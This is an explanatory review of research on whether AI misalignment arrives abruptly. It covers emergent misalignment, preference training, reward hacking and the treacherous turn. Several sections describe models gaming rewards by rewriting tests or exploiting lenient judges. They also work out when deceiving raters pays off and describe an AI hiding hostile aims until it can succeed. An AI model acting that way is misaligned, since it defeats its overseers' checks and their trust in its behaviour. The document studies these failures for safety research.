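If misalignment is a sudden switch between two states, it should be possible to flip it back and forth. Rao and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using 6,000 financial questions that each had a risky answer and a safe one. They trained the model in three phases, either risky, safe, risky or safe, risky, safe. They trained only an *adapter*, a small set of weights added to the model, and kept the original weights frozen. They ran the experiment with both the smallest possible adapter and a much larger one.

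At first, the model seemed to switch abruptly between aligned and misaligned behavior. The misalignment rate rose sharply soon after training on risky advice began, then fell just as quickly after only 40 examples of safe advice. The model stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice, as if the safe examples had made it resistant.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues adjusted them to a similar length, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and further risky advice could misalign the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice, but they didn't establish why length had this effect.

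This result doesn't settle whether the pass mark produced the first jump. Rao and colleagues used the standard rule, which counts a response as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and they had the judge score only every 25th checkpoint. Both choices could have made the rise look more abrupt. Plotting the average of the scores they already had would have tested the pass mark's effect directly.

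Rao and colleagues looked for an abrupt change inside the model. Turner and colleagues had reported that the weights of the smallest type of adapter changed direction sharply during training, which suggested an internal phase transition. Rao and colleagues compared the adapter's movement over the five steps before each point with its movement over the five steps after, on a scale where a straight path gives -1 and a complete reversal gives +1. They found a spike at about step 200 of the first risky phase, but it didn't match the changes in the misalignment rate. Later phases had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

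This evidence is limited because it comes from a preprint and a single base model, and mainly from one subject. Something identifiable may also change inside the network even though no signal was found in the adapter's direction. In the same base model, Nadaf found a small set of directions in internal activity that separated reckless from cautious speakers. When he blocked those directions throughout fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking randomly chosen directions made no difference. Blocking the speaker-related directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the method isn't a practical cure. But the result shows that emergent misalignment can depend on a specific internal structure even if no sudden internal event accompanies its onset.

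### Abrupt changes under preference training

Fine-tuning on bad examples can change a model's behaviour, and so can *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to give the one people preferred. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, argues that DPO can cause abrupt changes that a scoring rule can't explain. He varied a setting called β, which governs the balance between following the preferences and staying close to the original model, and he treats a larger β as stronger pressure from the preferences. The usual derivation of DPO gives β the opposite effect, but this doesn't matter for whether behaviour changes abruptly as β varies.

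Pollanen trained three open 7-billion-parameter models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B) at 13 values of β, starting from a fresh copy each time. He tested them with 14 short probes of logic, arithmetic, formatting, resistance to false claims and the handling of negation. The score was again a margin, the length-adjusted difference in log-probability between right and wrong answers, which is positive when the model favours the right answer.

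In Mistral-7B, the average logic margin was positive only at β values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Pollanen calls this a "logic-positive pocket", a label that depends on applying a pass mark of zero to a continuous score. The margins appear to change gradually, rising from about -0.65 at β = 0.001 to around zero between 0.008 and 0.020, then falling to about -0.4. Within that middle range they vary between -0.06 and +0.16. Runs at a nearby setting that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so chance could explain which of these values came out positive.

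The formatting probes give better evidence of an abrupt drop. Mistral's margin on them fell from +4.44 at the lowest β to -0.62 at the next, and stayed negative at every higher β. That 5-unit fall is about 40 times the spread between seeds that Pollanen measured at a β of 0.006. However, each setting was run only once, and only one β was tested before the drop.

Mistral was also far more sensitive to the random seed than LLaMA-2. At a β of 0.006, its variance between seeds was 27 times LLaMA-2's on logic and more than 2,000 times LLaMA-2's on the probes of false claims. On those probes, the main run at a β of 0.010 scored +1.25, while five runs with the same settings averaged -0.75.

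Pollanen's main argument against a scoring artefact is that the path of training affected the results. One group of Mistral models trained for 200 steps at a β of 0.01. A second group trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. Averaged over five seeds, the first group scored +0.29 on logic and the second -0.12 (p = 0.032). Since both groups took the same test, the metric can't have created the difference. But the second group had twice as much training, and no group spent all 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra steps could have caused the lower score. A difference between two end points also gives little evidence about whether the change was sudden.

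Only Mistral showed this sharp reorganisation. LLaMA-2's logic margin stayed negative throughout while some of its other scores moved, and Qwen's scores traded off smoothly. Most of the probes test capability rather than alignment. The study is evidence that a continuous score can change abruptly during alignment training in at least one model, but it doesn't show that models become misaligned in this way.

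### Whether alignment has a calibrated continuous metric

Rao and colleagues write that alignment by definition "lacks a continuous, smooth, and calibrated metric". If so, nobody could switch to a graded score for misalignment, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for arithmetic when they replaced exact match.

The claim has two requirements, and the objection to the first, continuity, is weak. Rao and colleagues describe AI judges' verdicts as binary, but the judge prompt they print requires a number from 0 to 100. The verdict becomes binary only when they apply their pass mark. Average judge scores, probability-weighted scores and Nadaf's margin are all graded, as is the probability that a given question draws out a given behaviour.

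Calibration is harder to establish, because a 30 would have to stand for the same degree of misalignment whichever judge awarded it, and none of these studies shows that it does. Schreiber and Goldstein's main judge gave identical scores 94% of the time when it re-marked the same answers, but its agreement with a second judge was only moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Judges also work from different instructions. Rao's judge is told that the tester is worried the model might be harmful, a phrase that Gupta and colleagues consider leading, while the judge in *Semantic Containment* is simply asked for a rating.

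Comparisons with human judgement mostly cover the pass-or-fail verdict. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compares a judge's labels with people's on 320 answers. The judge flagged 85% of the answers that people considered misaligned and about 1% of the others. That is accurate enough to detect a misalignment rate of 20%, but if misalignment were much rarer, false alarms would outnumber correct flags, as in the earlier example of a judge with the same error rate. The comparison also doesn't show that a drop from 80 to 70 on the judge's scale means the same as a drop from 35 to 25.

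A continuous score can also measure the wrong thing. DPO directly trains a model to widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers, which is smooth and easy to measure. Across Pollanen's 13 settings for LLaMA-2, a wider gap went with worse logic (a correlation of -0.91), so choosing a model by the gap alone would have tended to favor one that reasoned badly.

Without calibration, whether a decline looks steady depends on the choice of scale, as it does for Epoch's index. Researchers can still find out whether anything was changing before the misalignment rate jumped by comparing the distribution of the judge's scores at different checkpoints. Relabelling the scale while keeping the scores in order can change the size of a shift towards lower scores, but it can't reverse the shift or create a difference between identical distributions. In the five-checkpoint example, scores would already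 be clearly lower at the second checkpoint than at the first, even though only about nine answers in 400 had fallen below the pass mark. In a run like DeepSeek-V3.1's, the same comparison over the first eight steps would help to show whether the model stayed the same during those steps.

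## Behaviour that switches when one strategy overtakes another

Some jumps are in the behaviour itself, rather than the result of applying a pass mark to a steady decline. An agent that can reach its goal in several ways will usually choose the most rewarding one. If the value of one strategy gradually overtakes that of another, the agent switches abruptly at the point where they cross. A partial-credit metric can't smooth out this change, because there is little middle ground between, for example, solving a programming problem and rewriting the tests that check the solution.

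### Two strategies whose values cross

Researchers have mostly studied such switches in *reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Developers can rarely compute the *true reward*, which measures exactly what they want, so they train the agent to increase a substitute, the *proxy reward*. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward at the expense of the true one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a high proxy reward usually goes with real quality early in training, but that strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from, and the two stop going together.

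Suppose that an agent's honest strategy earns a proxy reward of 10 at every level of capability, c, and that an exploit earns 7 + 0.5c. The two are equal at c = 6. Suppose also that the true reward is 10 for the honest strategy and 2 for the exploit. An agent that always chose the better-paid strategy would switch at exactly 6. Real agents are less consistent, and researchers often model their choices with a *softmax* rule:

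probability of strategy i = e^(V_i / T) ÷ (sum of e^(V_j / T) over all strategies j)

V_i is the value of strategy i to the agent, and T is the temperature. At a low temperature the agent nearly always picks the most valuable strategy, and at a high one it picks almost at random. The table uses a temperature of 0.1.

| Capability | Value of exploit | Chance of choosing exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
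|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.0 | under 0.01% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 0.7% | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 50% | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 99.3% | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 11.0 | over 99.99% | 11.0 | 2.0 |

The true reward collapses between c = 5 and c = 7, while the proxy reward stays level and then rises gently. The collapse does not come from a pass mark, because the true reward is a graded score. Its sharpness does depend on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the chance of choosing the exploit rises only from 38% to 62% over the same range, and the true reward falls from 7.0 to 5.0.

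*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric reason to expect such switches. It describes each strategy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The total reward is then a weighted sum of those frequencies, and the possible strategies together form a solid with flat faces and corners. The maximum reward is always reached at a corner. As the weights shift gradually from the true reward towards a proxy, the best strategy stays at the same corner for a while, then "snaps to a different endpoint".

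They also ran experiments in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. In 19.3% of them, the true reward eventually fell as they optimised the proxy harder. That figure includes small and gradual falls, so it doesn't measure how often the switch is sudden.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for sudden switches in four simulations: traffic control, COVID-19 outbreak response, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for diabetes. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on each, and measured the true reward separately. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

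| Simulation | What the true reward measures | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell in larger networks | Fall was abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
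| COVID-19 | Health, economic and political costs | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Same | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points scored with smooth movement | Gives smoothness too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Cost of treatment to the patient | Measures health risk, not cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell as network size increased in five of the nine cases. In four of those, Pan and colleagues saw a phase transition, in which the true reward dropped sharply.

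The clearest example in "The Effects of Reward Misspecification" is a simulated motorway with a slip road. Simulated human drivers control most of the cars, and the agent controls a few that need to join. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose 20 cars would all travel at 24 metres per second if the last one joined, but the other 19 would travel at 27 if it stayed stopped. The average speed would then be about 25.7, so the proxy reward would be higher even though one car never finished its commute.

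Whether the other cases count as misaligned depends more on what the true goal is taken to be. In the outbreak simulation, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as misaligned because strict rules before any visible crisis could cause public unrest, but many public-health officials would prefer the larger network's policy. In the insulin case, larger networks made patients safer at a higher cost.

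Pan and colleagues measured only the rewards of the strategy each network adopted, so they didn't observe the values of two strategies crossing. They also report that the proxy reward rose rapidly at the transitions, whereas in the two-strategy example it only bends upwards. The rapid rise suggests that larger networks found an exploit that smaller ones couldn't learn. The experiments therefore show that behaviour can switch as networks grow, but they don't establish whether a gradual crossing is the cause.

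### Why the proxy gave no warning

A developer who watched only the proxy reward would have seen the agent improve. Comparing the proxy with the true reward beforehand wouldn't necessarily have helped. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between the two over 30 simulated runs of each agent, early in training and again at its highest proxy reward. Most of the correlations were clearly positive, even where larger networks went on to hack the reward. Such a correlation reflects only variation within what the agent already does. If its cars always merge, smoother merges improve both speed and commutes, and the data include no cases where a car never merges.

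The correlation was negative in the average-speed version of the merging task, so checking it would have revealed a problem. But this check requires the true reward, which a city or a health agency may observe only occasionally.

Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies without it. They gave each detector a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network that behaved acceptably, and measured how much an unknown policy's actions differed from what the trusted one would have done in the same situations. The five tests contained 74 policies, and one author had labelled 38 of them as problematic after comparing their true rewards. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

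The best result was 88.9%, on a highway bottleneck. But each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one test, and on the average-speed merging task they scored 53%, 55% and 71%. The detectors measure how different a policy is, so they could also flag one that is much better. They need the finished policy, so they could stop a developer from deploying a bad agent but couldn't predict that the next one would be bad.

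### Reward hacking in language models

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) finds the same split between proxy and true reward in language models. The researchers trained an open coding model with 14 billion parameters on programming problems, rewarded it for the share of tests passed, and left three loopholes in the testing software. One loophole let the model return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeded. The pass rate on these flawed tests climbed to 86%. The pass rate on a complete set of tests that played no part in the reward peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

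The training reward can't show this switch because it depends only on how many answers the checker accepts (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026). If accepted correct answers fall from 60% to 20% of all answers while accepted hacks rise from 5% to 60%, the reward rises from 65% to 80%.

Beigi and colleagues also changed the reward partway through training, which Pan and colleagues had not done. At about step 180, when the model was hacking around 40% of the time, they copied it and trained the copies under different rewards. With the complete tests as the reward, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. When they restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, hacking rose back above 25% in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps the first time. When they instead closed two of the three loopholes, most hacks used the one still open. These results fit the two-strategy account well, since the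 model kept both strategies and used whichever earned more reward.

Whether training moves a model toward an exploit depends as much on the reward for honest answers as on the reward for the exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The training method compares each response with others to the same problem, so a worthless answer gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's usual answers. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An exploit accepted 40% of the time would therefore beat honest effort on the hard problems but not on the easy ones.

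After the researchers planted exploits in its training data, the model began using them in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. The two problem sets also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

Researchers disagree about whether larger language models hack more. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that larger and coding-specialised models were more vulnerable under identical training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, declines to infer a general effect of scale from hacking rates across models, because those models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. It cites a comparison within one family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and a version with further reinforcement learning 13.9%. With only two models, the comparison cannot show whether the rise was gradual or sudden.

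### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more dangerous switch, the *treacherous turn*, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In this scenario, an AI system whose aims conflict with its makers' cooperates while it is weak, because they would otherwise stop it, and turns against them once it is strong enough to succeed. Its aims stay the same, but misbehaviour becomes a better way to achieve them than cooperation.

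*Deceptive Alignment* describes how a machine-learned system could behave well only to preserve its future influence, and treats Bostrom's scenario as the extreme form of this failure. It warns that the consequences could be catastrophic if such a system controlled large-scale infrastructure when it stopped behaving well.

In *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*, Steinhardt, one of Pan's co-authors, put numbers on a milder case, in which a model learns from human ratings on a scale of 1 to 7. An ordinary good answer gets 6, an undetected deception 6.5, and a deception that the rater catches 1. Deception pays if its average rating is above 6, so the break-even success rate is:

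(6 - 1) ÷ (6.5 - 1) = 91%

Deception earns an average reward of 5.95 when it succeeds 90% of the time and 6.06 when it succeeds 92% of the time. A model that always chose the strategy with the higher average reward would never deceive at 90% and always deceive at 92%, although its skill at deception had hardly changed.

Steinhardt adds that the real change would be less abrupt, because some raters and questions are easier to fool than others. Suppose success rates across questions are spread evenly over a range of 20 percentage points. With an average of 80%, no question is above the break-even rate. With an average of 85%, about 20% of questions are above it, and with an average of 90%, about 45% are. Deception still rises from no questions to almost half of them while the average success rate improves by 10 points.

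### Whether failed attempts would give it away

If weak systems misjudged their chances of deceiving people, some would try and fail before any system could deceive reliably, and their developers would notice. A system that expected to succeed 95% of the time but actually succeeded half the time would fail as often as it succeeded.

It is less convincing for a system that is merely inconsistent. In the two-strategy example, the agent sometimes picks the exploit before it becomes the better strategy, but it would do so about 67 times in 10,000 runs at c = 5 and less than once at c = 4. Failed attempts would be plentiful only shortly before the switch.

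A system that judges its chances well would make no attempts until success was likely. With Steinhardt's ratings, it would start at a success rate of about 91%, and raters would catch up to 9% of its attempts. If it tried a hundred small deceptions, raters would almost certainly catch it soon after the switch. But a treacherous turn may need only one attempt, which would have about a 91% chance of succeeding with no earlier failure to warn anyone. The reply therefore works much better against frequent, small deceptions than against a single decisive one.

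The little direct evidence comes from reward hacking and partly supports the reply. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two models learning to solve programming problems in a setting where they could rewrite the tests. For roughly the first 10 training steps, they tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then solved the problems legitimately for about 15 steps, before returning to test rewriting with a method that worked. The same three phases appeared with all five random seeds for both models. The failed attempts would have given ample warning to anyone who checked the first 10 steps, but someone who looked only at the next 15 might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

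Developers can also remove the warning themselves by penalising each failed attempt they find, which may teach the model to behave well only where they would catch it. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, honest rewards nearly eliminated hacking but didn't remove the ability behind it, which is why hacking returned so quickly. As far as the researchers could tell from the models' behaviour, none of them planned to wait for a better opportunity, so the results are weak evidence about a system that would.

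### Who could measure the gap

In the two-strategy example, the switch could have been predicted from the exploit's value minus the honest strategy's value. This difference is -2 at c = 2 and -1 at c = 4, and a straight line through those points reaches zero at c = 6. The switch would be hard to predict from the agent's behaviour alone, because at c = 4 the agent chooses the exploit about once in 22,000 runs.

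Developers write the proxy reward, so they can measure the value of any strategy they can think of. In the traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues could have programmed a car to stop on the slip road and computed the average speed without training a network. This check would probably have shown that stopping earned more reward than merging at every network size, and that the change with size was in the network's ability to learn to stop. A forecast therefore needs to estimate both how much reward the exploit earns and how likely the agent is to find it.

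Before training, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the starting model produced each worthless pattern by how often the judge accepted it. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time would earn about six rewards in each training step of 256 responses. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model took up an exploit, the first exploit it took up was the pattern with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that exploit in only six of them. The researchers also recorded predictions before training for ten further runs, and nine were correct.

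The researchers had to plant the patterns because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 types they were looking for. Without planting, no exploit took hold within the 300 steps of training. The method would miss a pattern that nobody had listed.

At checkpoints during training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other models graded the replies. The share of hacks that the model fully understood passed 35% about 40 steps before hacking became frequent. Some checkpoints hacked less than 5% of the time but often showed this understanding, and their hacking rate 20 steps later was 37%. Beigi and colleagues chose the 35% threshold to describe their own runs, so other tasks may need a different one.

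The starting rate of hacking is a poorer guide to when hacking takes over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that a model that hacked more before training could take longer to reach the point where half its responses were hacks. The order of the problems, the number of responses per problem and the learning rate all affected the timing. A simulator fitted to ten training runs of a small model was more successful, predicting the median takeover step for a larger model with an average error of 11.3%. The simulator covers only loopholes that appeared in those runs and that the researchers' software could recognise.

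All of these measurements need access to the reward and the training run, which outside testers rarely have. Even the developers of a system like Bostrom's would lack some of the information. They could estimate its success rate by instructing it to deceive them, if it tried its best, but they would also need to know how much it valued success and feared being caught. If an undetected deception in Steinhardt's example were worth 20 instead of 6.5, the break-even success rate would fall from 91% to 26%. Asking the system wouldn't settle this, because a system waiting for a chance to deceive them would have good reason to give a reassuring answer.

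## Averages that hide abrupt changes in a few cases

A smooth curve can also mislead, because an average can stay level or improve while a model's behaviour changes completely on a small share of inputs. Suppose a developer runs each new model on 10,000 safety prompts, and 100 of them ask for help with something especially dangerous, such as making a nerve agent.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
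| Failures on the 9,900 other prompts | 297 (3%) | 198 (2%) |
| Failures on the 100 dangerous prompts | 0 (0%) | 90 (90%) |
| Failures on all 10,000 prompts | 297 (2.97%) | 288 (2.88%) |

The small improvement on the other prompts removes 99 failures, while the collapse in the dangerous category adds only 90, so a chart of the overall rate would make the model look slightly safer.

The result depends on how the developer mixed and weighted the prompts. With 200 dangerous prompts among the 10,000, the same changes would have raised the overall rate from 2.94% to 3.76%. If the suite had 20 categories and the developer weighted them equally, the average would have risen from 2.85% to 6.4%. None of these weightings is right, because the harm a failure does doesn't depend on how many prompts of that kind a tester wrote.

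The simplest remedy is to publish a failure rate for every category, which requires no new tests. Some categories will look bad by chance. Among 100 categories of 100 prompts each, all with a true failure rate of 2%, the worst would typically show about 6%, which is easy to distinguish from 90%. Category rates can still miss failures too rare to turn up in 100 prompts.

### A fall in one score out of nine

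An average has hidden an abrupt change in a real case, although the behaviour involved isn't dangerous. Huang, Liu and colleagues had 49 language models hold short emotional-support conversations with a simulated user (*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, 2026). Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including *advice restraint*, which means holding back solutions when the user only wants to be heard. From OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points (95% interval 1.67 to 3.17), while the average of the nine scores fell by only 0.32. In the other 25 transitions between successive models, advice restraint never fell by more than 0.5.

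Huang and colleagues write that GPT-5 "looks flat-to-improved" on the aggregate, but the average in their own comparison fell. Advice restraint fell by 2.44 points, which lowered the average of nine scores by only 0.27 points. A reader who saw only the average couldn't tell one large fall from nine small ones.

The scores are also less reliable than they look. Two judges apparently read the scale for self-contradiction, one of the nine qualities, in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 222 conversations 8 or higher on this quality, and GPT-5.4 scored 218 of those below 3. When the researchers told GPT-5 to listen and not advise unless asked, its advice restraint score rose by 3.46 points with the main judge but only about half as much with two others. The researchers explain that the main judge scored GPT-5's default answers unusually low, so the original fall of 2.44 is probably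 too large as well. On real support conversations, the judges' scores correlated with the participants' own ratings at only about 0.40.

GPT-5 probably gave more unsolicited advice than GPT-4.1, since such advice was about 1.9 times as common in a separate count. But the researchers compared finished models, so their data can't show whether the behavior appeared suddenly during training.

Separate scores can also distinguish models whose averages are nearly the same. *EMPATH* (2026), a safety benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, did this for three leading models. But it used one conversation per measure for each model, and some models' results varied more than others' across repeated runs, so chance may explain some of the differences.

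### Many jumps that add up to a smooth curve

Averages can also smooth out a whole series of jumps. Suppose a model learns K skills during training, and its score on each one follows an S-curve:

average score at step t = (1/K) × sum over all skills k of 1 / (1 + e^(-(t - c_k) / w))

Here c_k is the step at which the model is halfway to mastering skill k, and w sets how long the change takes. With w at 10 steps, the model goes from 12% to 88% on each skill in 40 steps. If there are 100 skills and the model learns one every 100 steps, the average rises by about one point per 100 steps for 10,000 steps. On a normal chart this rise looks like a straight line, even though the model learns every skill abruptly.

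If the model learned 50 of the skills at the same step, the average would jump by 50 points, whereas learning a single skill suddenly would move it by only one point. As with Epoch's index, a smooth average is therefore evidence against a sudden change in many skills at once, but not in a single skill.

Training loss can hide a single jump even more easily, because it averages over every token of text. Baherwani and colleagues found jumps by choosing a skill, such as copying a repeated series of numbers, and testing the model on it at each checkpoint. A developer who worries about an unknown danger needs a way to find jumps without choosing the skill first.

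### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, propose such a method. They begin by recording the loss on each token instead of averaging over the whole test set. If a model suddenly learns a skill, its loss should drop at the same time on all the tokens that need the skill. Grouping tokens whose loss curves move together might reveal what the model has learned.

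Grouping tokens by their loss curves isn't enough when one token needs several skills. To write the tens digit of a sum, for example, a model has to add the right column and also carry a 1 if the units column came to 10 or more. The loss on that token is then a sum of S-curves. Two unrelated skills that the model learns at the same time would also end up in one group.

Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore split each token's loss a second time, by direction in *weight space*. A network's weights are the coordinates of a point in this space, and training moves that point. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to the weights. If learning to carry depends on movement in one direction and learning to add the columns depends on movement in another, the loss can be divided between the two directions.

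They call the method POLCA, short for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation. It has three steps.

1. **Choose the directions.** At regular points in training, they find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions they have already collected. They later drop any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run, because there the weights were mostly swinging back and forth.
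2. **Divide up each change in loss.** Between one checkpoint and the next, they estimate how much of the change in a token's loss came from movement in each direction.
3. **Group the tokens.** For each direction, they add up the changes over time, which gives every token a curve of its own. A clustering program then groups tokens with similar curves.

The second step rests on a standard approximation from calculus. For one token and one direction:

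change in loss ≈ g × m + ½ × h × m²

For a given direction, g is the slope of the token's loss, m is the distance the weights moved, and h is the curvature of the loss. The change in loss is then gm + hm²/2. If g is -2, m is 0.03 and h is 10 in one direction, the change is -0.06 + 0.0045, or -0.0555. If g is 1, m is 0.05 and h is 4 in another, the change is 0.05 + 0.005, or +0.055. The token's total loss falls by only 0.0005, so its ordinary loss curve looks flat. POLCA would show the loss falling in the first direction and rising in the second.

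Calculating the curvature separately for every token would take too much computation, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the curvature for the whole data set. They acknowledge that one assumption behind the estimate is probably wrong, but this seems to matter little, because leaving out the curvature term gave almost the same groups.

### Carrying a digit, and English grammar

The arithmetic experiment is the stronger test because the researchers knew which skills the task required. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers, then tracked its loss on the 5,000 digits in the answers to 1,250 sums.

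Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves largely separated them by position, since the model learned the thousands, hundreds, tens and units at different times. It didn't separate the digits that needed a carry from those that didn't. Only 51% of the digits in the best group needed a carry. In sums of random digits, a carry reaches the tens column 45% of the time and the hundreds column just under 50%, so that group was hardly better than a random selection. With POLCA, 97% of the digits in the best group needed a carry, and the group contained about three-quarters of the relevant digits that did.

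POLCA had an advantage in this comparison because Kangaslahti and colleagues reported its best group from up to 50 directions, while ordinary loss gave them only one set of groups to choose from. Trying many directions doesn't explain the whole difference, because an older method that splits the loss by individual weights reached only 79% with the 50 largest weights. But 50 random directions produced a group that was 90% carries, so much of the gain comes from splitting the loss by direction, and less from choosing the directions carefully.

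Choosing directions carefully mattered more for finding late changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues call a breakthrough *hidden* if it comes after the ordinary loss has levelled off, which was around step 1,000. By their measure, 35.5% of POLCA's groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with 3.1% for random directions and none for ordinary loss. The measure is based on the point where a curve's rate of change shifts the most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. So the 35.5% shows that many groups changed most noticeably after step 1,000, but not how abruptly they changed. The plotted curves give better evidence of abruptness, though only for a few directions.

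The researchers also trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical label. One group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, the loss fell for one group as it rose for another, much as the failures did in the safety suite. One of these two groups contained phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and the other contained similar-looking phrases that don't, such as items in a list.

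The English groups had no answer key. A program labelled them by parts of speech, and the researchers refined the labels after reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each group. A person can find a pattern in many sets of ten sentences, so the English result supports the method less strongly than the arithmetic result does.

Kangaslahti and colleagues show that a smooth loss curve can contain abrupt changes, and that a developer can sometimes find them without a list of skills. They studied digits and grammar in two very small models, and they measured loss on given text, not what a model does when someone asks it for help. None of their experiments tests a dangerous behaviour, and it is unknown whether deception or skill at hacking would appear as a group of this kind.

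The method would also be hard to apply to a large model because it needs frequent checkpoints and repeated calculations of curvature, both of which the researchers name as obstacles. One of its filters is badly suited to safety work. For each direction, the researchers discarded every token whose loss rose along it, but a tester who feared that a model was getting worse in a few cases would want to examine those tokens. The filter removed nearly half the digits in the arithmetic experiment and over half the tokens in the English one.

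### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A steady error rate can also hide a change in the kind of mistake a model makes. Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions many times, and each is right 80% of the time. The first always gets the same 80 questions right and the other 20 wrong. The second gets each question right on 80% of its attempts. If a user asked each question five times and took the majority answer, the first model would still be right 80% of the time, but the second would be right 94% of the time.

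Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this difference to ask how advanced AI systems are likely to fail. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around that average. The main measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance divided by total error. Measured by the Brier score, both models in the example have an error of 0.40. The consistent model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0%. The inconsistent model has a squared bias of 0.08 and a variance of 0.32, so its error-incoherence is 80%.

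The distinction between bias and variance matters for the fear that a system might pursue a goal its makers didn't intend. Such a system should fail repeatedly in the same direction, which would show up as bias. If a system's failures are mostly variance, the harm would be more like industrial accidents.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, usually collecting 30 answers to each question. The tests covered science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, chosen as an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt, so a tester who asked only once would have recorded one attitude or the other by chance.

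Their most consistent finding is that errors become more incoherent as models reason for longer or take more actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern. Among answers to the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were much less consistent with one another, although about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest was quite noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate for all questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Google's Gemma 3 models followed the same pattern on the general-knowledge test, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models didn't become less consistent on the hardest questions.

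The mix of bias and variance in a model's errors can change while the total error falls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 on some hard questions. As the model grows by a factor of N, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to N^-0.5 and the variance in proportion to N^-0.2. For a model 100 times larger, they would be 0.03 and 0.04. The total error would fall from 0.40 to 0.07, but the share due to variance would rise from 25% to 57%. Someone who tracked only the total would miss this shift. The shift is gradual, though, and Hägele and colleagues don't report any sudden change in the mix.

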